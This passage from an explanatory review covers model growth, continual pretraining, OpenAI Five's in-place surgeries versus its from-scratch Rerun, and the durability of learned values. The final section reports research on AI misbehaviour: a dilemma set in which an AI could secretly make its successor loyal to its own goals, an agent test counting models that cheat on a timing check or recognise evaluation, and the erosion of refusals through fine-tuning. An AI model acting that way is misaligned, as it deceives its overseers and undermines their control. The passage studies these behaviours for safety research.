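Their explanation is that old weights make up less of the enlarged network as the growth factor rises. The original has half as many parameters as the new model at a factor of 2, but only an eighth at a factor of 8. The starting point therefore becomes more like a random one, while the inherited part may still hold the network in a poor region of the loss. For Net2Net on language models, training from scratch had caught up by the end of the scheduled budget even at small factors, so Net2Net didn't help at any growth factor.

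Doubling was the most reliable choice, and Mallik and colleagues recommend it when measuring the bound is impractical. Du and colleagues found that stacking worked best with a growth factor of 2 to 4, but larger jumps could also work. A 32-layer model grown from two layers still beat training from scratch, although one grown from a single layer did not. Whether a jump works evidently depends on the method as well as the jump's size.

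Longer training also reduces the benefit. For models that roughly doubled in size, Mallik and colleagues estimated that the advantage was most likely to last up to about 20 tokens per parameter, and that models trained from scratch would eventually overtake the enlarged ones. Du and colleagues trained a stacked 410-million-parameter model for much longer and found that the speed-up fell from 53% at 400 billion tokens to 31% at 700 billion. They expected some advantage to remain even after 8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to more than ten times the data they used.

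Mallik and colleagues don't count the compute used to train the small model, since a developer may have downloaded it. A developer who has to train it first would need a larger benefit for growth to be worthwhile. Learning-rate settings tuned on the small model worked increasingly badly for shrink-zero-perturb as the growth factor rose, unless the researchers rescaled them for the new width.

### Growth in very large models

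Developers have built some very large mixture-of-experts models by enlarging smaller trained networks, mostly with methods that don't exactly preserve what the network does. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that began as a 14-layer network. Its developers trained that network on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, then trained the result on about 20 trillion tokens. In their smaller experiments, the loss rose just after stacking, then fell faster than in randomly initialised models and ended lower.

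Wang and colleagues grew a model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters over a trillion tokens of training. They doubled the number of layers after 600 billion tokens and the number of experts after another 300 billion. The grown model's average accuracy was 10.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional computation. This comparison excludes the computation already used to train the 17-billion-parameter model. In smaller experiments where they included the computation used before growth, the grown models usually matched models trained from scratch or did slightly better.

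They also found that interposing beats stacking once a model is well trained. Weights in trained language models tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones, and interposing keeps this gradual rise. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer straight after the last, which in their 3-billion-parameter model caused a sudden drop in weight size, about ten times the normal difference between neighbouring layers. The advantage of interposing appeared at around the compute-optimal amount of training, which may be why Du and colleagues, who grew their models early, did so well with stacking.

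Doubling the experts leaves the network's output nearly unchanged if the router's weights are copied too and twice as many experts are active. Wang and colleagues added noise equal to 1% of the normal spread of the weights, which raised accuracy by about one point over exact copies. Starting the new experts from random weights was much worse. Preservation and final performance again conflicted. Doubling the experts kept the model's scores steadier at the moment of growth, but doubling the layers generally gave the better final model.

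The balance may shift when training data are scarce. *SPRI* (2026) compares ways of upcycling a dense translation model by how much each changes the model's output probabilities and how different it makes the experts. It concludes that, without large-scale pretraining data, developers should make the experts different while preserving as much of the original behaviour as possible. A long training run can rebuild abilities that an approximate method damages, but a short one may not. Adding experts in stages is another way to limit the disruption. *EMO* (2026) does so on the grounds that creating many at once can be too aggressive.

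Growth can also go wrong without any visible sign. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes growing a dense model with 1.78 billion parameters in stages into a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts, using a single machine with eight processors. Several mistakes broke something the training depended on but still left a plausible saved model or a plausible loss. Shravan also abandoned a procedure that periodically merged newly trained weights into the main ones, because it made training diverge at 120 billion parameters even though it had worked in models with under a billion.

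Exact growth makes some of these mistakes easy to catch. Developers can run the old and new models on the same inputs before any further training, as Lok did, and any difference beyond rounding error means something is wrong. Approximate methods change the outputs even when implemented correctly, so the same test cannot distinguish a mistake from the expected disruption.

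## When is reusing a language model better than training a new one?

The old model is already trained, so the choice between reusing it and training a new one depends on how much each further training token improves the model. The old model starts with a lower loss but may improve more slowly than a new one. Reuse therefore tends to be better when the further training is short, and its advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

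A pretrained model's head start on a new dataset can be surprisingly small. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates it by measuring the old model's loss on the new data and calculating how much computation it would normally take to reach that loss. For a model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, the estimate was a third of the computation planned for a second stage of 55 billion tokens. By this measure, pretraining on the 6 trillion old tokens was equivalent to training on only about 18 billion new ones. The estimate is used to choose a learning rate, and it may understate the old model's head start because two models with the same loss can learn at different speeds.

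### The standard recipe for continual pretraining

Language models usually finish pretraining with a learning rate of a tenth of its peak or less, which is too low for learning a large new dataset efficiently. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested a simple remedy. They re-warm the learning rate, raising it back to about its original peak over the first 1% of training steps, and then lower it again along a cosine curve:

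learning rate = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(π × progress))

Progress runs from 0 to 1. With their usual peak of 0.0003 and minimum of 0.00003, the learning rate is 0.000165 halfway through. They also replay some of the old data throughout training to limit forgetting.

Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of text. They then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of a newer English collection or about 200 billion tokens of German web text. In these runs they replayed old data, drawing 5% of the tokens in the English run and 25% in the German run from the Pile. The continued models did about as well on average as new models trained on both datasets together. The English result also held for a model with 10 billion parameters. For a developer who already had the old model, the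 English update required training on 300 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for retraining. Replay did not increase the total because each replayed token replaced a new one.

A higher peak learning rate made the models learn more of the new data and forget more of the old. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on one kind of source at a time, such as books and then code, rather than on a mixture.

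### More than a hundred updates in a row

These experiments covered only a few large updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a series of 113. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens of web text from May 2013, then updated them on each later collection up to July 2024. In the longest runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on text from every month up to its cutoff.

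The table gives results for the larger models. The three middle columns show the loss on unseen web text minus the loss of the last retrained model, so lower is better. The final column gives the last model's average score on 22 standard tests, where higher is better.

| Method | Total training tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6 |
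| Updates with 50% replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a peak learning rate that falls from update to update | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6 |

Without replay of older data, the continually trained model was best on current text but got worse on text from older months. With replay and a falling peak learning rate, it almost exactly matched the retrained models on older months and beat them on current and later ones. The retrained models did worse on current text partly because they could be up to two years out of date.

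The updated model needed 2.6 times less computation than the seven retrained models together. This saving applies to a developer who needs a current model throughout the period. A developer who wanted only the July 2024 model could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used in total, and it would have scored slightly higher on the standard tests. Once the previous month's model exists, though, the next update takes 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 220 billion for a new model.

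For these small updates, the best fixed peak learning rate was about a thirtieth of the original, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had returned to about the original peak. Replay helped with some subjects and hurt with others. It made the models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. It made them better at predicting the documentation of NumPy, an older library that appears mostly in earlier text, though retrained models did better still.

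### How longer pretraining slows later learning

Liew and Kato measured how the length of the first stage affects the second. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each base model on general web text for D1 tokens. Then they either continued on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued on web text, for D2 tokens. This formula fitted the final loss best:

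L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets, and A sets the overall scale. The factor D1^(−α1) reflects that a longer first stage lowers the loss at which the second begins. The exponent on D2 determines how quickly the loss falls during the second stage. Because α3 is positive, the loss falls more slowly after a longer first stage, whereas if α3 were zero, the speed would be the same for every base model.

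For models doubled in size by stacking, a version of the law that includes model size has α1 = 0.087, α2 = 0.119 and α3 = 0.003. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the natural logarithm of D1 is 23.0, so the exponent of D2 is −0.119 + 0.003 × 23.0 = −0.050. Each doubling of D2 then reduces the data-dependent part of the loss by 3.4%. After 1 trillion tokens, the exponent is −0.036 and each doubling reduces that part by only 2.5%.

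A longer-trained base model therefore starts ahead but improves more slowly, so a less-trained one should eventually catch up. Taking logarithms shows where:

log(L − E) = log A − α2 log D2 + (α3 log D2 − α1) × log D1

D1 appears only in the last term, which is zero when log D2 = α1/α3. The curves for all base models therefore cross at the same point, whatever their values of D1:

D2 = exp(α1/α3)

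Before this point the bracket is negative, so more pretraining gives a lower final loss. Beyond it, more pretraining gives a higher one.

With the stacking values, α1/α3 is 29 and the crossing comes at about 4 trillion tokens. That figure is almost useless as a forecast because Liew and Kato give α3 to only one significant figure. The crossing would come at about 60 billion tokens if α3 were actually 0.0035, and at about 1,300 trillion if it were 0.0025.

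Liew and Kato looked for the crossing and found no clear sign of it. They doubled a 15-million-parameter model and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, by which point the differences between base models were no larger than the noise. They also doubled a 0.5-billion-parameter model, using base models pretrained on between 9 billion and 74 billion tokens. The longest-trained base gave a loss 0.008 lower than the shortest-trained one after 148 billion tokens of second-stage training, and 0.004 lower after 258 billion. The gap was narrowing, as the law predicts.

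In the same 0.5B-to-1B comparison, the grown models were ahead at first, but their progress slowed and a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually reached a lower loss. The grown models lost their lead even though the comparison counted only their second-stage tokens and left out the training that produced the old weights. Mallik and colleagues expected models enlarged by their own method to be overtaken too.

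Liew and Kato also estimate that the head start for a 100-billion-parameter model doubled by stacking would vanish at 13 trillion tokens. Pretraining the small model on that many tokens, enlarging it and training it on 13 trillion more would give the same loss as training the large one from scratch on 13 trillion. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest base model used to derive the law had 1 billion parameters.

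The slowdown matters less when the model stays the same size. Leaving out the α3 term raised the typical error of the fit from 0.0028 to 0.0078 for stacking, but only from 0.0016 to 0.0021 for continued training on code. The law describes only the loss on second-stage data, so it could fit perfectly even if the model forgot much of what it had learned earlier.

### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

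Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even while its pretraining score is still improving. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints to handle images, the image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, but some older abilities got worse.

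A language model that has been pretrained for longer can end up worse after fine-tuning. One proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. In experiments on small models, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. If extra pretraining lowered a model's loss by 0.05 but raised the damage from fine-tuning from 0.10 to 0.20, the fine-tuned model's loss would be 0.05 higher than without the extra pretraining.

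The effect appeared only within a limited range in these tests. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, or 150 times the compute-optimal amount. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or only about 430 per parameter. Their results don't show whether a longer run would produce it there too.

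The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) that the falling rate is a large part of the cause. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the error grows and training moves away from that region. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore lets the model settle where the curvature is up to ten times higher, and a later fine-tuning step of the same size does more damage there.

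SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, helps separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data, because its developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly when the rate began to fall, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The amount of data may still matter in its own right, since Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in models of 15 million to 90 million parameters that all finished with a learning rate of zero. However, the models trained on more data had also trained for more steps at low rates.

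Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of the schedule by pretraining models without ever lowering the learning rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the best conventionally trained one before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above it afterwards. Their 1-billion-parameter model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead. Models overtrained on 2 trillion tokens also did better after fine-tuning if the rate had never been lowered. The gains are modest, but the researchers changed the suspected cause itself and tried a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for every model.

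A developer who expects to reuse a model therefore has good reason to keep a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls. Training from that checkpoint may not prevent the slowdown that Liew and Kato found, because their law also fitted runs that started from such checkpoints.

### What comes with the old weights

The tokenizer is hard to change without losing the weights attached to each token, which is why Solar Open 2 kept its predecessor's. Li and colleagues likewise kept one tokenizer for eleven years of web text. Ibrahim and colleagues kept one built only from the Pile even when they continued training on German, but they warn that it may become a serious bottleneck as new data move further from the text it was built on. If a tokenizer splits a typical word of the new language into three tokens where a better one would use two, the same text takes 50% more tokens.

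Adapting an existing language model can be better than training a new one, even if the existing model's tokenizer suits the new text poorly. Najem-Meyer, Kaplan and Romanello (2025), in *Don't stop pretraining! Efficiently building specialised language models in resource-constrained settings*, compared the two approaches for classical scholarship, a field whose texts switch between several languages. Training a new model allowed them to use a tokenizer made for the field, but this did not necessarily improve performance. Adapting an existing model consistently did better, even when little text was available for the adaptation. The existing model already had knowledge of language that a small specialist collection could not supply. This finding may not apply to developers with enough text to pretrain a large general model.

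A reused model is also still affected by its earlier training data, including data the developer would now leave out. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models finished with a clearly higher loss on English than models trained on English in both halves. Some of this gap may come from seeing less English, although Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for training to largely converge.

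Replacing 30% of the training batches with a small sample of the later English data, from the start of training, reduced the gap. Only the developer of a new model can do this, because a finished model's early training can't be changed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialist data. Models that had some music data mixed into pretraining were better at predicting it after fine-tuning than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. This advantage grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, at 3 billion parameters. Retraining is therefore more attractive when a developer already knows which data the old model should have had.

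### What developers report doing

Developers reuse models across generations, sometimes with substantial changes to the design. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built V3.2 by continuing to train its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. The only change in architecture was a component that scores earlier tokens and selects which of them the model will use, whereas the old design used them all. DeepSeek had also continued training an earlier model, V2, to improve that model's coding. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the company took a checkpoint from before the learning rate had fallen and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay.

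For *T5Gemma 2* (2025), Google started from the pretraining checkpoints of Gemma 3, which handles input and output in a single network. It rearranged the weights into a design with one part for processing input and another for generating output, then trained the new model on about 2 trillion tokens. Developers can evidently reuse a model's weights in a different architecture if they can follow the change with a long second stage of training.

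Companies can also reuse models built by other developers. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining the model on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then on passages of up to 256,000. It then did a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. Because Cursor did not have to pay for the original pretraining, the case for reuse was even stronger than usual.

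Other developers trained Olmo Hybrid and the largest K2-Horizon model entirely from scratch, and Solar Open 2 almost entirely from scratch. All these examples are open models or products built on them, so they do not show how common reuse is among closed models.

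## What happened when OpenAI Five was upgraded in place and then rebuilt?

OpenAI Five was a large system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. From June 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI kept training the same network while its engineers changed the network's design, its inputs, the actions it could take and the version of the game. They then trained a second network from scratch in the final set-up. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes both runs.

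The network learned by playing against itself, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions per hero. For each decision, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose from thousands of possible actions. The final version had about 159 million parameters. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting those its opponents abandoned. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

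OpenAI had usually trained each major revision from scratch (OpenAI, 2018). This became impractical once training took months and changes came every week or two. The game's publisher also kept releasing new versions, including one that OpenAI adopted eight days before the match against OG.

### The rule for each surgery

The team called each transfer of old weights into a new set-up a *surgery*. When only the design of the network changed, the new network had to satisfy

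π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

Here π is the *policy*, the function that turns an observation into a probability for each action. This is the Net2Net requirement applied to actions. If the old network attacked with probability 0.7 and retreated with probability 0.3 in some position, the new one had to have the same probabilities there, not just win equally often.

This rule doesn't work when the inputs change, because the old and new networks then receive different lists of numbers. The team instead compared them in the same game situation:

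π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every game state s

E is the code that turns the state of the game into the network's inputs. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, use the same condition and automate part of the work. Their program traces which inputs interact with which weights, then compares the old and new designs to find the weights it can copy. When they added 12 inputs per hero, it transferred 98.68% of the parameters.

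### An exact surgery and an approximate one

The team could easily add an input without changing the network's output by giving the input a weight of zero. In October 2018, for example, they added timers for when certain creatures and bonuses would next appear. If a unit receives inputs of 3 and 5 with weights of 2 and 1, its total is 11. A new input of 40 with a weight of zero leaves the total at 11, whereas a random weight of 0.5 would raise it to 31. Later training can still change the zero weight.

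The team widened ordinary layers by adding units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which is also how continual backpropagation initializes new units.

Doubling the size of the network's main layer in August 2018 was harder. This layer was an *LSTM*, which feeds its own output back into itself at the next time step, giving the network a memory. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 units raised the network's total parameter count from 43.8 million to 156.7 million. Berner and colleagues considered an exact surgery impossible here, because random new weights would disturb the old units through the feedback loop and zero weights would leave the new units permanently identical to each other. They used small random weights, choosing the largest size that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating against reference opponents.

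A mixture of the two might have been exact. Random weights into the new units and zero weights from them to everything else would make the new units differ from one another without affecting the old ones. SCALE later used a similar arrangement in language models.

### What went wrong

Berner and colleagues report more than twenty successful surgeries and many failed attempts. The ten-month project included only 180 days of training because of restarts and reversals.

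One failure involved "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately. A hand-written script had controlled buyback until the team handed it over to the network all at once. The network initially used it worse than the script had. As in Lok's experiment, the damage came from the training that followed. The network began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. The team found it safer to introduce such changes gradually, from 0% of training games to 100%, and to go back and proceed more slowly if the agent's rating fell.

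The optimiser's records of past gradients also did not fit the enlarged network. After each surgery, the team ran training for several hours with a learning rate of zero so that the records could adjust before any weights changed. They also had to convert all the stored older versions that served as opponents. An inexact conversion would have left those opponents permanently weaker.

The method made it hard to remove anything. When an input became obsolete, the team usually had to keep it and set it to a constant. One leftover was a set of 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment on how selfishly the heroes played. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that replacing these numbers with zeros made the network win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse, and the team could not explain why zeros helped.

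### Rerun

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a new network, *Rerun*, from random weights. The table compares the two runs.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | June 2018 to April 2019 | About two months in 2019 |
| Computation | About 770 petaflop/s-days before the OG match | About 150 petaflop/s-days |
| Game rules and inputs | Changed repeatedly | Final set-up from the start |
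| Main layer | 2,048 units, later 4,096 | 4,096 units throughout |
| Training settings | Many experiments during the run, some reversed | A simpler schedule based on the first run |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computing done in a day at a million billion operations per second. These figures cover only updating the weights, which was roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games.

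Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after training with about a fifth of the computation. The team had only wanted to check that their final code could reproduce the original result, so they stopped training while Rerun was still improving.

The paper is inconsistent about how long this took. The main text gives both "2 months" and the dates May 18 to June 12, 2019, which are less than a month apart. An appendix gives the end date as July 12 and lists a change of settings on day 42, so "June" is almost certainly a misprint.

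Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major surgery would have taken 40 months instead of 10, based on twenty surgeries and the two months Rerun took. By the same reasoning, the restarts would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive and say that in practice they would have made fewer changes. The number of surgeries is also uncertain. Raiman and colleagues give both 18 and 20, while the appendix to the main paper lists 15 dated sets of changes, which would give 30 months. The two-month figure also comes from a finished design with well-chosen settings. An earlier design might have learned more slowly, although it would also have had a lower standard to reach.

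The two routes worked well in sequence. Surgery let the team test each new feature on a strong player, including features that matter only at a high level of play. Rebuilding once at the end added about 20% to the computation. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the final environment is known in advance, but they could not have built Rerun without what they learned from the first run.

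### Did the old weights hold OpenAI Five back?

Berner and colleagues report that the network they had repeatedly modified plateaued at a lower skill level than Rerun, the network trained from scratch. The inherited weights may be part of the reason, but the two runs also differed in other ways that favoured Rerun.

OpenAI Five switched to the last major version of the game on April 5 and stopped training on April 22, so it had less than three weeks' practice with rules that Rerun used throughout. It also used a much smaller network for its first two months, and some of its training settings were poor. Before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate within a few days, and later concluded that people under time pressure should not choose such settings by intuition.

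The network still improved early on with its old weights. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the version from August 2018, eight months earlier.

Starting from scratch also had a disadvantage. One item in the game, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. When Rerun began using Rapiers, a feedback loop made it play worse, and it kept improving only when OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned. OpenAI suspects that the long run avoided this problem because it had added the Rapier only after the heroes were learning entirely from rewards shared by their whole team. This suggests that the order in which a network encounters new things can help it as well as hinder it.

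Loss of plasticity could also explain the plateau, but an agent may stop improving because it never tries the right actions. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a way to tell these causes apart. They freeze the last layers of the network, h_old, and add two identical copies of new random layers, one of which they subtract:

output = h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x)

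Only h_new and the earlier layers continue to train. The two new parts cancel each other out at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but it has fresh weights to learn with. In the Atari game Phoenix, adding these parts doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving, which suggests that the agent had lost plasticity. In Assault, adding them made no difference, because the agent had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before.

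Berner and colleagues don't report a direct comparison for OpenAI Five, which would have continued training the old network in the final environment with Rerun's settings and amount of computation. Without that comparison, and with only one run of each kind, nobody can say how much of Rerun's advantage came from starting with random weights.

The case also provides no direct evidence about values. OpenAI designed the reward at the start of the project and made only minor adjustments afterwards, and it compared the networks mainly by win rate. Berner and colleagues did find that as Rerun trained, its estimates of the chance of winning in a replayed game against OG moved closer to OpenAI Five's. But that is agreement about a fact, who is winning, rather than about which action to choose.

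### Training a new agent with help from an old one

Surgery works only if the new design can contain the old one. A more flexible method is to let the old agent teach a new one. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the new agent's loss:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher. The student chooses the actions during play, and the teacher provides its action probabilities for the situations the student reaches. The factor λ falls during training, so the student eventually learns only from reward.

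Schmitt and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a score of 100 represents human level. A small teacher scored 39.7. With its help, a larger student reached 56.9 after 10 billion frames, while the same design trained from scratch for the same number of frames reached 51.9. This comparison does not count the teacher's training. With λ fixed at 1, the student stalled at 41.2, close to the teacher's level. Timing also mattered, since four of the six schedules that lowered λ steadily to zero beat training from scratch and two did slightly worse.

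In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues found that the head start could be temporary. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, a student with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but then an agent of the same design trained from scratch caught up. On a balloon-navigation task, students with a teacher beat agents trained from scratch, but continuing to train the old agent worked best. The old agent had trained on a wider region than the others, which probably explains its lead. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a new agent could inherit undesirable traits from the old one.

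These controlled tests were much smaller than OpenAI Five. OpenAI used a related method at a scale similar to OpenAI Five's in a project that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its engineers rarely trained a policy from scratch, and when they changed the network's design, they first trained the new network to imitate the old one. This shows that the method is practical in a large project, but not how the resulting policy compares with one trained from scratch.

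More recent work on language models suggests that how the new model learns from its teacher also matters. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It earned more reward in training than a model trained without the imitation step, but did no better on unseen tasks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with distillation on the student's own answers. The two methods gave similar scores at first, but reinforcement learning then improved the distilled models substantially more. Longer supervised fine-tuning lowered the final scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

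Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting from scratch. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition that year, describes going back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and training it on all the data collected since. It reports that this reliably freed the robot's policy from habits it had become stuck in during continuous training, but the evidence is four rollbacks by one competitor, without a controlled comparison. The method would also have been difficult for OpenAI Five, because Berner and colleagues found that training slowed markedly when the game data were even a few minutes old.

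## Do learned values survive further training?

Only some learned values survive further training. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can weaken sharply after fine-tuning on harmless material such as school mathematics, although mixing in a few old safety examples prevents most of the loss. Dispositions that models acquire in pretraining have lasted better in the few experiments that tested them. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and much of it concerns refusals, which are only a small part of what people usually mean by values.

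### How researchers measure a model's values

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, usually as judged by another model. It takes little computation, but a model can score well by refusing too much. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protected model that had an attack success rate of 2.3% but refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for an unprotected model. The measure also doesn't cover a model's behavior when nobody asks it for anything harmful.

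Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure opinions instead. They ask a model 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collect five answers to each. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. The model's stance on a topic is the average over that topic's 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. However, a model's opinions in conversation may not predict what it does when it can act.

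Dilemmas are a slightly closer test of how a model acts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 scenarios for *Alignment Pretraining*, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Small models often favour the first or second option regardless of its content, so the researchers asked every question in both orders. A model with no preference for either action would then choose the bad one about half the time, which makes scores near 50% hard to interpret. The scenarios are also short and artificial, and a model that picks the right letter might still behave differently during a long task.

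*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an agent task that tests what models do. The team asked models to speed up a program, timed by a script the models were not allowed to edit, and counted how often they cheated. A model can pass such a test because it lacks the skill to cheat or because it recognises the test, so the team also checked, on a set of dilemmas, how often models showed signs of knowing they were being evaluated.

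### When a language model acquires its values

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances greatly and quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised its average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

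These changes reflected the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up opinions from them.

The next stage is usually *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Bhatia and colleagues tried three such methods with standard datasets, and the stances changed much less. They call the change minimal, but that seems to understate it for some topics. On climate change, two of the methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27.

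The data explain much of this stability, because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets differed mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When the answers supporting immigration were labelled as better, training with the DPO method raised the model's support for it by 0.53. The PPO method left the stance almost unchanged, probably because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. A value can therefore look stable only because the later training data don't address it.

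Google DeepMind's team found a similar pattern in much larger models. They took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The models behaved very similarly on refusals, dilemmas and cheating, so reinforcement learning and other later stages seem to have added little. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families, and the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

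### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. More surprisingly, they also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca weakened it, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues recount in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025).

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which refusing is the old task and learning the customer's data is the new one. They first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded similar. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task, both in per cent.

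| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Replay that matches the old model's output scores (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Replay with an added unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Correcting updates that would raise the loss on safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
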